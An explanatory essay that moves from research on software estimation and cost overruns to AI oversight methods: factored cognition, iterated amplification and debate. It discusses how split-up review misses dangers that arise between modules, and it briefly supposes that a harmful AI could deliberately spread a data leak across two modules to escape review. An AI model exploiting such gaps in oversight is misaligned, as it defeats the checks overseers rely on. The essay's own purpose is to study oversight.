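An estimator can also list the parts of a task and then give a single figure for the whole, without estimating each part. Psychologists call this unpacking. Kruger and Evans introduced it to research on time estimates in 2004 with an experiment on Christmas shopping, which Hadjichristidis, Summers and Thomas summarise in *Unpacking Estimates of Task Duration*. Participants predicted how many days they would need to finish their shopping, and those who first listed the people they were buying for predicted more days. Kruger and Evans argued that people don't naturally think of a complicated task in enough detail, and that making a list brings neglected parts to mind.

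Hadjichristidis and colleagues found that some reminders lower an estimate, so the explanation above is incomplete. It predicts that a reminder can only raise an estimate or leave it unchanged. They showed 152 students a dictionary entry in plain text and the same entry with its formatting, and asked how long it would take to make the first look like the second. The average answer was 8.5 minutes without a reminder, 12.7 minutes when the question mentioned adding special phonetic characters, which people expect to be slow, and 6.2 minutes when it mentioned italics and boldface, which people expect to be quick. The students reminded of italics and boldface had more information about the task than those given no reminder, but they seem to have treated the whole job as being like the easy part.

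Estimates also depended on whether the step mentioned came early or late in the task. In another experiment, 101 students imagined that they had just come home from jogging and had to get ready for a date. With no reminder, they expected to need about 58 minutes. Students reminded that they would have to take off their jogging clothes expected to need about 74, and those reminded that they would have to put on the clothes they had chosen expected to need about 49. Only the difference between the two reminders was statistically significant. When the students who read about the last step later listed what they had thought of, they included the earlier steps, but they had allowed less time for each activity. In a follow-up with 67 people, those given the early step had pictured the preparations more thoroughly. Hadjichristidis and colleagues think a late step makes people look back on the rest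 of the task as if it were already over.

These effects appeared only for steps that people would not usually think of separately. Mentioning a shower or getting dressed, which most people think of anyway, did not significantly change the estimates. A checklist of only obvious items may therefore do little, and an item that sounds quick, such as "install the program", might even lower the estimate. Nobody in these experiments carried out the task, so the results don't show which estimates were realistic.

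Thinking about the end of a project can still help planners, despite the results for reminders about late steps. In all four experiments by Wiese and colleagues, people who planned a task backwards, starting with its last step, predicted a later finish than people who planned forwards or in any order they liked. In the experiment that recorded when people finished, planning backwards also made the predictions less over-optimistic. The backward planners had to work through every step, whereas the students preparing for a date read about only one. A later predicted finish doesn't necessarily mean that people expected more work, because finish dates also depend on interruptions and other commitments.

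Wiese and colleagues also note that earlier researchers found unpacking less effective when a task has few parts, when the parts are easy, or when the task is far in the future. The last condition is a problem for large projects, whose integration work often comes years after the first estimate.

### What people do when they add

The remaining source of error is the addition. The sum of the most likely times for several tasks is usually lower than the most likely total, and Halkjelsvik and Jørgensen ran four studies to see whether estimators allow for this. In the first two, professionals with experience of estimating gave figures for individual tasks that were inconsistent with their figures for the total. The third study traced the inconsistency to people adding uncertain quantities as if they were fixed. Depending on which figures they added, the total could be too low or too high, and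 the range around it could be far too wide. The fourth study suggested that people make the same mistake with other uncertain quantities, so it is probably not specific to time or to project work.

The bottom-up instructions in Jørgensen's experiment could easily have led teams to make this mistake. Teams had to agree on minimum, most likely and maximum hours for every activity, and then for the whole project. Simply adding the activity figures would tend to make the total too low and the range too wide, but the teams' totals were too high on average and their ranges were too narrow. The teams were 86% confident on average that their range would contain the actual hours, but only 43% of the ranges did, and this rate was the same for both methods. Errors in the estimates must have outweighed any error from adding them wrongly.

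### Which way the total goes

Whether a sum comes out low therefore depends on how much work the list omits, how far people misjudge the parts that are on it, and which value they add up. The first two are easy to combine. If f is again the share of the work missing from the list, and b is the average percentage by which people overestimate the listed work, then

estimated total / true total = (1 − f) × (1 + b).

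The sum is too low whenever b is less than f / (1 − f). If people overestimate each part by 10%, as in the first office-task experiment, the total is still high enough when about 9% of the work is missing. If a quarter of the work is missing, they would have to overestimate the rest by 33%. Forgetting that much integration and testing would easily outweigh the overestimation that psychologists found with short tasks.

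Offsetting the error from adding most likely values can require even larger overestimates. In the ten-task project described earlier, an estimator who forgot no tasks would have to overestimate each task's most likely time by about 70% for the sum to match the average total.

People tend to overestimate small pieces, but each further division also creates more connections between pieces that aren't part of any piece. A planner who divides a project into hundreds of small tasks could therefore get a total that is too high or too low, depending on which effect is stronger.

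The experiments with short tasks can't show how often generous estimates for the parts make up for missing work in a real project, because the tasks hardly affect one another. Delivering letters doesn't create mistakes in the proofreading, for example, and the results of the tasks don't have to fit together, so there was almost no integration work to forget.

In one experiment, participants had to coordinate to build with Lego. Teams of two predicted that they would need a total of 23 minutes of working time, and teams of four predicted 30. The actual averages were 36 and 53 minutes. People expected the larger team to need more time but greatly underestimated the increase, an error researchers call the team scaling fallacy. The predictions were for the whole task, so the experiment shows that people can underestimate the extra time that working together takes even when they don't add up parts.

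The software experiments used real projects, but only three, each with a single outcome. As Moløkken-Østvold points out, another team building from the same specification might have needed more hours or fewer, so some of what looks like estimation error may be luck. Neither software study with professionals gives the hours spent on integration, so nobody can check whether the bottom-up estimates missed that work in particular.

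The projects were also small. The largest took 2,365 hours, or about 16 person-months, while COCOMO II predicts about 465 person-months for an average system of 100,000 lines. If integration takes a larger share of the work as systems grow, a method that did well on a 766-hour project could do badly on a project 30 or 100 times as large.

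## What the records of finished projects show

Most project records hold only an estimated total and an actual total, so they show how large overruns are but very little about what caused them. More detailed records could in principle show how much of a typical overrun comes from integration work and interactions that nobody estimated.

The IT project with 443 tasks, described earlier, is more informative because it has both figures for every task. The team overestimated more tasks than it underestimated, yet the total ran 15% over the estimate. The team spent all 407 extra hours on listed tasks, so missing work can't explain them. Any unlisted work would add to the overrun. The tasks averaged only about 7 hours, but some took four or five times as long as predicted. Halkjelsvik and Jørgensen attribute the overrun to this long tail, but that doesn't explain why the slow tasks were slow. Interactions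 may have contributed, because a listed task can take longer when somebody else's part doesn't work with it.

### How often projects overrun, and by how much

Moløkken and Jørgensen, in *A Review of Surveys on Software Effort Estimation*, compared ten surveys published between 1984 and 2002. They concluded that 60 to 80% of projects run over budget or schedule, and that the average overrun in cost or effort is probably 30 to 40%. The best-known of the ten, the Standish Group's 1994 "Chaos report", gave a much higher average of 89%. Standish, a consultancy, refused to explain how it chose its projects. Its questionnaire also seems to have had no option for projects that finished early except "less than 20% overrun".

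None of the other surveys used a random sample, and in those that reported a response rate, between 23% and 51% of the people contacted replied. Moløkken and Jørgensen suspect that managers understate their overruns and blame customers too often. They also found a lack of surveys that analysed the reasons for overruns in any depth, so we can't work out from this literature what share of the 30 to 40% overrun comes from integration.

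But in a larger collection of about 4,000 software projects that Halkjelsvik and Jørgensen mention, overestimates were as common as underestimates, and the median overrun was around zero. The mean overrun was 107% because a minority of projects had very large overruns. If most teams forgot a large block of integration work, the median project should overrun too, unless generous estimates for the listed work made up for it. The experiments with short tasks suggest that generous estimates can offset forgotten work, but we can't tell from project totals whether they did so here.

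Overruns may also grow with project size, as one would expect if estimates for large projects leave out more integration work. In Halkjelsvik and Jørgensen's review of the research, estimates for small software tasks did not tend to be too low, while projects of at least 100 hours had a median overrun of about 20%. They suggest that larger projects have more things to forget and a higher risk of severe problems. In a Dutch survey by Heemstra and Kusters, 55% of projects above 200 person-months overran by more than 10%, compared with 28% of all projects. But in an American survey by Jenkins and colleagues, small, medium and large projects were equally likely to overrun.

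Choosing suppliers on price can produce overruns even when nobody forgets any work. In InfoQ's *What We Do and Don't Know about Software Development Effort Estimation*, Jørgensen names clients' focus on low prices as a major cause. Suppose five firms bid for a job, and their estimates follow a bell curve centred on the true cost, with a standard deviation of 20%. The lowest of the five will be about 23% too low on average, so a client who always picks the lowest bidder will see an average overrun of about 30%, close to the average in the surveys. Jørgensen reports that in-house projects, which face less price competition, show no tendency towards underestimation and sometimes tend towards overestimation. Both kinds of project need integration, so this suggests that forgotten integration is not the main reason for the average overrun.

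### A long tail and a proposed cause

*The Empirical Reality of IT Project Cost Overruns* (Flyvbjerg, Budzier and colleagues, 2022) covers 5,392 IT projects that finished between 2002 and 2014. About half of the records came from US federal agencies, through freedom of information requests. The rest came from 29 of the 367 firms the researchers asked. Among the 4,677 projects with both an estimated and an actual cost, the median project cost exactly what its owners had estimated, while the mean cost was 1.8 times the estimate. Overruns are probably somewhat worse than this, because the records exclude cancelled projects, and firms that track their costs may also manage them better.

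Of all 4,677 projects, 1,870 (40%) went over budget and 495 (about 11%) cost more than twice their estimate. The article describes those 495 as 26.5% of the observations, but that is a share of the projects that went over budget, as the journal explains in an *Author's clarification* (2023).

Among those 495 projects, the overruns follow a power law, which means that the share of projects beyond a given point falls by the same factor each time the overrun ratio doubles. If x is the actual cost divided by the estimate, the fitted curve for x above 2 is

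share of the 495 projects that exceed x = (x / 2)^(−1.3).

Therefore, about 41% of the projects that exceed any given x also exceed twice that value. The table compares this pattern with the lognormal curve from the ten-task example, for a project whose estimate equals its median cost.

| Actual cost | Share of projects, lognormal curve (σ = 0.6) | Share of projects, fitted power law |
|---|---|---|
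| More than 2 times the estimate | 12% | 11% |
| More than 4 times the estimate | 1.0% | 4.3% |
| More than 8 times the estimate | 0.03% | 1.7% |

The two curves give the same share of projects costing double their estimate, but under the power law, costs above eight times the estimate are more than 60 times as common as under the other curve. Flyvbjerg and colleagues also fitted a lognormal curve directly to their data, and the power law fit the overruns clearly better. Costs above ten times the estimate were even more common than the power law predicted.

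Most of the estimates were "most likely" figures with a reserve of at most 15%. With a tail like this, a company that adds up such figures for all its projects will set aside far too little money, even if its typical project finishes on budget. This is the same error as adding the most likely times of tasks, and again it occurs even when the estimates leave out no work.

Flyvbjerg and colleagues propose that the tail comes from interdependence between the components of an IT system, where a problem in one component causes problems in those connected to it. To show that this could produce a power law, they simulated a project with 300 components, each expected to cost one unit. Of these, 148 have no connections, 150 can affect between one and five others, one can affect 25, and one can affect 75. In each of 5,000 runs, a randomly chosen component overruns by between 0.1 and 280 units. Every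 component it affects then overruns by the same amount, and so do the components that those affect, until the connections run out.

If the first component has no connections, the project can cost at most 300 + 280 = 580 units, which is less than double its budget. But if the component with 75 connections overruns by 140 units, at least 76 components overrun. The project then costs at least 300 + 76 × 140 = 10,940 units, or 36 times its budget. The simulated overruns had a power-law tail that fell at nearly the same rate as the tail of the real overruns.

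The simulation shows that overruns spreading between components can produce a power law, but it is weak evidence that they produced this one. Flyvbjerg and colleagues acknowledge that they did not test the mechanism on real projects. They had no theory or data for estimating the size of these knock-on effects, so they assumed that an overrun passes undiminished from one component to the next. The simulation also matches the real projects only partly. Its tail begins at about 29 times the budget and contains roughly 18% of the simulated projects, while the curve fitted to the real projects puts only about 0.3% of them beyond that point.

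The real records also contain some evidence against the explanation. Larger projects usually have more components that can affect one another, so interdependence should give them a fatter tail. When the researchers divided the projects into three groups by estimated cost, they found no significant difference between the tails. This test is imperfect, because a large project with a very low estimate is counted as small. The most extreme overrun in the data came from a job to customise a workflow, which was budgeted at $1,500 and cost $425,000. It seems more likely that somebody misjudged the whole job than that problems spread between its parts.

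### Where the claim about integration comes from

The idea that integration is expensive and easy to overlook is much older than these records. In *The Mythical Man-Month* (1975), Fred Brooks, who had managed the development of IBM's OS/360 operating system, estimated that a program written as a component of a larger system costs at least three times as much as the same program on its own. One reason is that programmers must test it in combination with the other components, and the number of combinations grows quickly. Brooks based this estimate on his judgement as an experienced manager, not on a set of project records. In presenting his cost models, Boehm similarly warns against adding up separate component estimates.

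*Six Forms of Software Cost Estimation* (Jones, 2007), a chapter of the book cited earlier, also gives no data for the figure of 25% for quality assurance, technical writing and integration. The figure doesn't show how much of this work is integration, or how often planners leave it out.

Jones also uses the figure to criticise a method other than summing subtasks, in which the planner starts with a total for the whole project and divides it among phases such as design, coding and testing. He considers a detailed list of activities, each with its own estimate, by far the most accurate manual method. He advises planners to start from his standard list of 25 activities, which has separate entries for integration, integration testing and system testing, and delete what they don't need. His remedy for missing integration is therefore a longer list of parts. He offers no data for his accuracy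 ranking either, although he writes from long experience with corporate clients.

If planners routinely left out a quarter of the work, projects would overrun by a third, which is consistent with the surveys' average of 30 to 40%. But low bids can produce the same average, and so can a few projects with very large overruns among many that finish on budget. To distinguish between these explanations, researchers would need records that list estimated and actual integration hours separately from other work.

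### Whether effort grows faster than size

Project records might provide indirect evidence. If integration and interactions take up a growing share of the work in larger systems, the exponent that links effort to size should be above 1, as it is in COCOMO II for an average project. Researchers have disagreed for decades about whether it is. Kitchenham examined the disagreement in *The question of scale economies in software* (2002), and Comstock, Jiang and Davies still found no consensus in *Economies and diseconomies of scale in software development* (2011).

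Jørgensen and Kitchenham, in *Interpretation problems related to the use of regression models*, cite a review of twelve studies in which the exponent relating effort to project size ranged from 0.66 to 1.49. Eight of the twelve exponents were below 1, which would mean that large projects need less effort per unit of size, the opposite of what most practitioners believe. At an exponent of 0.8, a system ten times as large would take only 6.3 times the effort.

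Jørgensen and Kitchenham trace much of this conflict to the statistics. Researchers usually fit a line that predicts the logarithm of effort from the logarithm of size, and the slope of the line is the exponent. They could equally well predict size from effort and turn the result around. If size determined effort exactly, both methods would give the same exponent. In real data the relationship is loose, and the two answers differ by a factor of r², where r is the correlation between the two logarithms:

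exponent from predicting effort = r² × exponent from predicting size.

Suppose the two logarithms have the same spread and a correlation of 0.8, which is typical of software data. Predicting effort from size gives an exponent of 0.8, so doubling the size multiplies the effort by 1.74, while predicting size from effort gives an exponent of 1.25 and a multiplier of 2.38. Both exponents were wrong for the artificial data that Jørgensen and Kitchenham generated with these properties, in which the true exponent was exactly 1.

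Errors in measuring size are one reason for this. People count lines of code in different ways, so some of the highest counts are partly due to overcounting. Those projects took less effort than expected from their counts, which flattens the line. Errors in recording effort distort the reverse calculation in the same way.

For projects at a large telecom company, the usual method, predicting effort from size, gave an exponent of 0.52, while the reverse method, predicting size from effort, gave 1.47. Jørgensen and Kitchenham ran both methods on ten data sets. The usual method never gave an exponent significantly above 1, and the reverse method never gave one significantly below 1. The eight studies that found savings in large projects may therefore have done so because they used the usual method. The records don't show that the practitioners are right either, since the reverse method produces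 the opposite result just as easily.

COCOMO II may predict effort well even if its exponent is a poor guide to the underlying causes. The exponent, about 1.10, is not firm evidence that adding up ten separate estimates would miss a fifth of the effort a large system takes. Even a well-established exponent above 1 would not show that integration was the cause, because extra management and communication would have the same effect.

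### Checklists and comparisons with past projects

Some of the better evidence that forgotten work contributes to low estimates comes from projects whose estimators used checklists. Halkjelsvik and Jørgensen report that estimates for these projects were 10% too low on average, compared with 38% for projects without checklists. For a project that takes 1,000 hours, those averages correspond to estimates of 900 and 620 hours. A checklist reminds people of activities they tend to forget, so if it caused the improvement, omissions probably accounted for a good part of the gap.

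However, the projects that happened to use checklists may have differed in other ways from those that did not. At one Norwegian consultancy, projects also overran less when the firm was in frequent contact with the customer and when the contract shared the risk between them. A well-run project could easily have both of these features as well as a checklist. Jørgensen adds that checklists tailored to a company make estimators more likely to include enough reserve for risk, which would raise estimates even if nobody had forgotten a task. The figures also cover forgotten work of every kind, not just integration.

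People who estimate by comparison with finished projects don't have to remember every subtask, because the totals for those projects already include the work that a list might miss. In a survey by Bergeron and St-Arnaud, included in Moløkken and Jørgensen's review, the most accurate estimates came from people who relied on such comparisons or on expert opinion. According to Jørgensen, many companies use neither checklists nor historical data.

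The comparison can mislead if the earlier project was unusual. Halkjelsvik and Jørgensen describe a large government organisation that completed a software project with an exceptionally skilled team, then used that project's hours as the estimate for a similar one. Productivity on the new project was more ordinary, and it ran so far over budget and schedule that the organisation had to cut its scope to avoid failure. When a close match is unusual, they suggest averaging its hours with the hours that normal productivity would imply. If a similar system took 1,300 hours but the company's usual pace implies 1,700, the estimate becomes 1,500.

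Both remedies have counterparts in AI oversight. A reviewer can work from a list of known dangerous combinations, or look at how similar complete systems behaved in use. The list won't include new combinations, and the track record helps only if the earlier systems really are similar. Estimators already have this difficulty with the largest software projects, and Jørgensen counts estimating them among the field's unsolved problems. These projects interact in complex ways with existing software, and few finished projects are comparable.

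## Factored cognition: what is lost when questions are answered separately

A reviewer with no list of known dangerous combinations and no comparable earlier system has to find dangers by asking questions. In factored cognition, each worker sees only a small part of the system, so whether anyone notices an interaction between two parts depends on which questions the workers ask and how much detail their answers include.

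### The procedure

Suppose somebody wants to know whether a new piece of software is safe to install. The procedure has five steps.

1. One worker receives the whole question, called the root question.
2. If it is too large to answer directly, this worker splits it into subquestions.
3. Each subquestion goes to a different worker, who sees only that subquestion and any material that comes with it. This worker may split it again.
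4. Each worker sends a short report to the worker who asked.
5. The worker who asked combines the reports into an answer, or asks something else.

Messages travel only up and down this tree, so two workers with neighbouring subquestions never talk to each other. In Ought's version, a message can also contain a pointer, a link to something too long to include, such as a book.

Christiano's *Humans Consulting HCH* (2018) describes an idealised version in which every worker is the same person. Hugh has a machine that answers any question exactly as Hugh would if he had the machine. He can consult a copy of himself, who can consult another copy, and so on without end. Christiano calls this HCH, for "humans consulting HCH". He considered it the best available precise definition of a person's "enlightened judgment", though he said it had plenty of problems.

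If every copy passes the question on unchanged, nobody ever answers it. In a comment on Christiano's post, a reader describes a strategy that does end, in which Hugh answers the questions he can and splits the rest. To prove a theorem, he might ask for three smaller results that together imply it. A copy working on one of these might split it into three even smaller results, and so on until some copy can write out a proof. Because the copies can't see each other's work, they might prove the same result thousands of times in different branches.

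Another reader asked what HCH could do with ten levels if each person had one day and could ask ten questions. That comes to 1 + 10 + 100 + … + 10⁹, or about 1.1 billion days of work. Christiano guessed that this would be roughly enough to get from knowing no calculus to general relativity if the copies could use pointers, but said that most people were less optimistic.

### Training a model to imitate the tree

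Iterated amplification, the training method introduced earlier, uses an AI model to approximate a billion copies of a person, since nobody can run the copies themselves. *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* (2020) uses the notation Amp(M) for a person who answers a question with the help of a model M. In the simplest version, each round trains M to imitate Amp(M).

M starts out answering at random, so at first the person gets no useful help and M learns only what a person can answer alone. If M imitated perfectly, each later round would add a level to the tree.

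To save human effort, Christiano and colleagues train a second model to imitate how the person splits questions and combines answers. This model then generates training examples for the first. In their toy experiments, a program stood in for the person and had to handle only 6,000 to 24,000 requests per task, while teaching a model the same tasks directly took tens of millions of examples.

The splitting doesn't have to be efficient. If ten copies working together do 10% better than one alone, M can still learn from them. But a team can do better on most questions and still miss the same danger every time. If Amp(M) approves software that leaks private data, M learns to approve it too, and then helps the person answer questions in the next round. Christiano and colleagues point out that M may learn to treat a problem as a whole instead of in pieces. Even so, if M detected the leak during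 training and rejected the software, its answer would count as an error because Amp(M) had approved it.

### Ten modules that each pass

Suppose an AI system has written an online shop's customer-support software in ten modules. The logging module records each failed payment, with the customer's name and address, in a log that only staff may read. The publishing module posts a daily summary of the log on the shop's public status page so that customers can see whether something is broken, giving the number of errors and quoting the latest entries in full. To decide whether the software is safe, a manager gives each module to a separate reviewer.

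| Worker | What the worker sees | Report |
|---|---|---|
| Logging reviewer | The logging module and the log's access settings | "Safe. Writes payment errors to a staff-only log." |
| Publishing reviewer | The publishing module, which reads a file called "error log" | "Safe. Posts a summary of the error log on the status page." |
| Eight other reviewers | One other module each | "Safe." |
| Manager | The ten reports | "All ten modules are safe, so the software is safe." |

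Each reviewer had good reason to approve their module. The logging module restricts its log to staff, and publishing error messages is harmless if they contain nothing private. But when a customer's card fails, the customer's name and address can appear on a public web page.

To notice the leak, someone has to know both that the log entries contain names and addresses and that the publishing module quotes them in full. The logging reviewer knows only the first fact, and the publishing reviewer knows only the second. Only the manager hears from both, so the leak might not be noticed until the manager compares their reports. Neither report mentions the names and addresses, but together they show that a public page uses a staff-only log. A manager who noticed this could ask what the log contains.

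If every report had contained only the word "safe", the manager would have had no evidence of the leak. The software wouldn't leak if the publishing module posted only the number of errors, but the ten verdicts would be the same. Any rule that uses only the verdicts therefore gives the same answer for both versions of the software, and is wrong about one of them.

So the manager can catch the leak only if somebody asks a question whose answer depends on both modules and gets the details needed to answer it.

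Details are more likely to get lost in a deeper tree. In a system with hundreds of modules, workers would summarise other workers' summaries, and both facts would have to reach someone who received reports from both branches. Suppose each summary has a 90% chance of keeping a given detail, independently of the others. If each fact passes through d summaries, the chance that both arrive is 0.9^(2d), which is 81% for one summary, 66% for two and 35% for five. The workers writing the summaries can't easily tell which details matter, because the contents of a staff-only log seem unimportant to anyone who doesn't know that another module publishes them.

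More reviewers per module would not help. *Paul's research agenda FAQ*, a guide to Christiano's ideas that he broadly endorsed, lists two ways to keep a group of AI agents trustworthy: making the group less vulnerable to inputs that cause it to behave unpredictably, and combining many unreliable answers into a reliable one. If three independent reviewers are each right 80% of the time, their majority is right about 90% of the time. But a hundred people reviewing the logging module would all correctly report that it restricts the log to staff, so a majority vote would have no mistakes to correct.

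The FAQ gives an example of well-meaning agents that collectively go wrong. Their operator wants to increase YouTube's revenue. One group of agents proposes increasing the number of views, and another group, which doesn't know what the views are for, does so by counting each view three times. The FAQ says how to combine agents to make them more capable without introducing this kind of behaviour remains an open question.

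### How many combinations there are

The manager could also ask about combinations of modules, including the 45 pairs, one of which is logging and publishing. But some dangers involve more than two modules. Suppose each module uses 15% of the server's memory during a nightly clean-up. Any six can run at once, but seven would need 105%, and the server would crash. Checking the modules in pairs would never reveal this.

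Each of the ten modules is either in a group or not, which gives 2¹⁰ = 1,024 possible groups. Leaving out the empty group and the ten groups with only one module gives 1,013. The table shows how quickly this number grows as modules are added, and how long one reviewer would take to check every group at 15 minutes each, without stopping.

| Modules | Pairs | Groups of two or more | Time to check every group |
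|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 45 | 1,013 | 11 days |
| 20 | 190 | 1,048,555 | 30 years |
| 30 | 435 | 1,073,741,793 | about 30,600 years |

Supporters of amplification are less worried by very large trees than a manager with human reviewers would be, because the trained model only has to predict the tree's answer. But the person would still have to find a way to split the question that covered every group of modules, and most groups never interact.

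### Asking better questions

The manager could instead ask each reviewer what their module reads, what it writes and who can see the result. The ten answers would be enough to map how data move through the software, including the log's path from the logging module to the publishing module and then to the public. Asking whether the log contains anything private would then reveal the leak, for a total of 11 questions instead of 1,013. The manager could find the memory problem just as easily by asking how much memory each module uses at night and adding up the answers.

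The manager doesn't have to prepare all the questions in advance. In the procedure Christiano and colleagues describe, the person asks one subquestion, reads the answer and then chooses the next. Other workers can ask subquestions too, so the publishing reviewer could ask someone what the error log contains before approving a module that publishes it.

Christiano and colleagues also consider questions about documents too long for one person to read, such as what the largest risks are in a hundred-page design. They suggest letting the person look at small parts as needed, and hope the question can be split until each piece depends only on isolated facts. But when a risk comes from an interaction between parts of the design, someone also has to bring the right facts back together.

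Asking about interfaces and following up on answers both depend on someone thinking of the right kind of danger. The leak and the memory problem need separate checks, since mapping the data would reveal only the first and adding up the memory only the second. A standard question can also get a careless answer. The consultancy's estimating teams didn't seem to think much about integration even when it had its own heading.

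Letting workers communicate more would reduce this dependence. In an ordinary design meeting, the logging reviewer would hear that another module publishes the log and object, but in the basic procedure that reviewer has already sent a report and left. Christiano has described a stronger form of HCH in which the copies can message each other directly and share a memory, so the logging reviewer could learn about the publishing module. But the more each worker has to read, the less useful it is to split the task. Ought also expected short messages to make the work easier to automate and to prevent some security problems.

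### Whether good parts make a good whole

John Wentworth, an AI alignment researcher, argues that an AI system does not automatically share the desirable properties of its parts, such as being understandable or safe. He understands how a transistor works, how to wire transistors into a processor, and how to program that processor to train a neural network, but he doesn't understand what happens inside the trained network. Similarly, a supervisor could watch every logic gate in a computer running a malicious program and see nothing wrong with any of them.

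Wentworth also considers organisations whose members all want the organisation to behave well. He thinks good intentions could be enough if members were each capable enough to predict how their actions would affect the whole. But people in a large organisation can't do this, and neither can the workers in HCH. The shop's reviewers have the same problem, since both want to protect customers but neither knows what the other module does.

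Ivan Vendrov replied that supporters of factored cognition would agree that understandable pieces don't necessarily form an understandable system, but they believe people can choose to combine the pieces so that they do. His examples are chip factories with billions of components, the Linux kernel with tens of millions of lines of code, and military operations involving millions of people. Vendrov agreed that the central problem is how to build a safe or understandable whole from safe or understandable parts, but saw this as more an engineering problem than a research one. He was more concerned that equally powerful but uninterpretable systems might be much easier to build.

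Wentworth and Vendrov disagree mainly about how hard the problem is, since Wentworth calls it hard and unsolved but not impossible. Vendrov's examples show that people can build enormous systems that work, but they are weaker evidence that a reviewer could find every danger before such a system goes into use. The engineers who build a chip factory decide how its parts connect, test them together and repair what goes wrong. Developers still find security flaws in the Linux kernel, some of them years old.

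An overseer could make AI-written software easier to review by requiring its modules to connect in a few simple ways. This is much harder inside a neural network, because training determines the connections. One researcher, describing work at ARC, the Alignment Research Center, explains that checking a network one neuron at a time would fail because deception can arise from how neurons interact, even though no single neuron can be deceptive. Each piece therefore has to be harmless and unable to coordinate with the others towards a bad outcome. Many of ARC's methods try to ensure this by estimating the network's behaviour from simple terms that, as far as the researchers can tell, are uncorrelated.

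ARC's requirement also matters for software written by an AI system that is trying to do harm. Such a system could spread a leak across two modules because it expected nobody to review them together. Christiano has since returned to lead ARC, and in *Returning to ARC* he gives it about a 10% chance of achieving its most ambitious goals before AI can do the research better than people.

### The comparison with bureaucracies

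In a 2022 post that he described as deliberately one-sided, Wentworth criticised problem factorisation, his name for splitting up intellectual work in this way. He called HCH an infinite bureaucracy and argued that ordinary companies already show how badly people split up such work. For example, a business owner knows what a contract should achieve, and a lawyer knows contract law. Both want a good contract, but Wentworth expects an owner who is also an expert in contract law to write a better one than the two could together. He saw Ought's disappointing trials with programming puzzles as further evidence.

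Wentworth accepts that people can split some tasks well, such as work on a production line. But overseeing AI this way would require people to split almost every problem that comes up, and he thinks failing to split even one important problem might ruin the scheme. He also worries that in a very large tree, some worker will eventually produce a false claim that sounds urgent, and others may pass it up to the top because it is convincing.

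People who replied to Wentworth pointed out that a company's employees have competing interests, while the copies of one person in HCH share the same goals. Copies are also easy to add, so a tree could devote most of its workers to coordination. Wentworth answered that he had worked at start-ups of about 20 people who nearly all wanted the same thing, and they still had plenty of trouble coordinating. An engineer who shared his doubts described teams of ten whose members constantly had to explain their work to each other, because the best solution to a problem with a laser, for example, might be to change an algorithm.

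Another reply was that developers could work out careful procedures once and have every copy follow them, whereas a company has to train each employee. Wentworth agreed, but said that if the scheme depended on such procedures, its supporters should make them central to their proposals and test them on people now.

The example of the shop's software suggests that shared procedures would help more than shared goals. The reviewers already shared a goal, and extra reviewers would have helped only if someone had asked them about the log. If every reviewer had followed a rule to list what the module reads, writes and makes public, the manager would have had most of the information needed to find the leak.

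Wentworth's contract example also compares a team with one person who has all the relevant knowledge, but no such person exists for the tasks amplification is meant for. Christiano and colleagues instead compare teams with ordinary individuals, and note that organisations often do much better than any one person could.

### The method or the questions

The manager missed the leak by choosing questions poorly. The procedure allows any worker to ask about interfaces and follow up on the answers, and 11 questions would have been enough. Ought argues more generally that a tree of workers can carry out any algorithm, so if the tree fails to solve a problem, the workers have failed to find the right steps.

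But factored cognition also makes choosing the right questions more important. Someone who read all ten modules might notice the leak without looking for it, after seeing names and addresses in one module and a public page in another. When each worker sees only one module, somebody has to think of the danger in advance, or a report has to contain a clue. A standard list of questions can cover familiar dangers such as leaks of personal data, but is much less likely to reveal a kind of interaction nobody has thought of.

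If the software is too long for anyone to read, no human reviewer will find the leak by chance either. An AI system that could read all of it might find the leak, but the manager would then have to decide whether to trust its report if it found nothing. Debate is meant to reduce the need for trust by rewarding an opponent who has read everything for pointing the judge to the logging and publishing modules.

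## Debate: whether an opponent can point to a danger between parts

In a debate about the shop's software, one AI system, the defender, would claim that the software is safe. Another, the critic, would earn a reward for convincing the manager that it isn't, so the manager would not have to think of the right question. To win, the critic has to find a dangerous interaction between parts of the software and show it briefly. Much of the theory since 2020 is about what happens when the critic can't do this.

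### The moves

The protocol that Irving and colleagues proposed in 2018 has five steps.

1. Both debaters receive a question.
2. Each states an answer, and the two answers may be the same.
3. They take turns making short statements, up to a limit.
4. A human judge reads the debate and decides which debater said the most true and useful things.
5. The winner gains exactly what the loser loses.

The debates are for training. Afterwards the system can simply give its answer, as in the second step.

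Irving and colleagues illustrate the protocol with the question of where to go on holiday. The first debater says Alaska and the second says Bali, which sounds warmer. The first replies that the traveller's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and the second replies that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. The debaters follow a single line of argument until they reach a statement the judge can check, without listing the beaches, the temperatures or the other possible destinations. A debater that abandons its line, for instance by switching to Hawaii, loses.

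A debater can win by refuting one statement, even if everything else its opponent said was right. The protocol therefore depends on the hope that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". Irving and colleagues say that only experiments can show whether this is true in a given setting.

### What a perfect debate could settle

Suppose the judge can make only quick checks, whose length grows no faster than some fixed power of the length of the question. The judge can answer some questions alone, and more if an AI system supplies evidence, just as checking a completed sudoku is much easier than solving it. Letting a critic respond to the evidence allows the judge to settle still more questions, and so does each further turn.

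PSPACE is the class of questions that a computer could answer with a limited amount of memory, however long it took. One example is which side wins a game of Go with a limit on the number of moves, if both play perfectly. Irving and colleagues proved that debate can answer any question in PSPACE if the number of turns can grow with the length of the question and both debaters play perfectly. Under those conditions, there is a quick judge for whom the right answer wins.

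To debate the Go question, the two systems play one game while the judge checks the rules and counts the score. With ten sensible moves per turn and 20 turns, there would be 10²⁰ possible games, but the judge watches only one. Its result is evidence about all the others because a perfect player who could have won by moving differently would have done so. The same reasoning applies to the prime-counting debate, where a range of a billion takes only about 30 halvings.

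*Debate is efficient with your time* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) calculates how little the judge has to read in a debate about a computation made up of simple logical steps. One debater writes out the result of every step, and the other points to one that is wrong. The judge reads the pointer, the disputed result and its two inputs. For a computation with about a million steps, the pointer takes 20 bits, so the judge reads 23 bits in total. Both this result and the one from 2018 assume that the debaters have unlimited computing power, so one of them always knows where to point.

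### Naming two modules at once

Suppose the defender claims that the shop's software is safe, and the critic replies that a customer's address appears on the public status page whenever a card payment fails. If the defender denies that the log contains addresses, the critic can quote the line of code that writes them there. If the defender denies that the page repeats them, the critic can quote the line that posts the log's latest entries in full. Either way, the manager has to read only a line or two. The critic could also have named any other group of modules, such as the seven that together need 105% of the server's memory.

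A critic in a debate learns to find good subquestions because they help it win. Irving and colleagues see this as an advantage over amplification, because debate can still work when there are too many possible subquestions for any human to pick out the useful ones.

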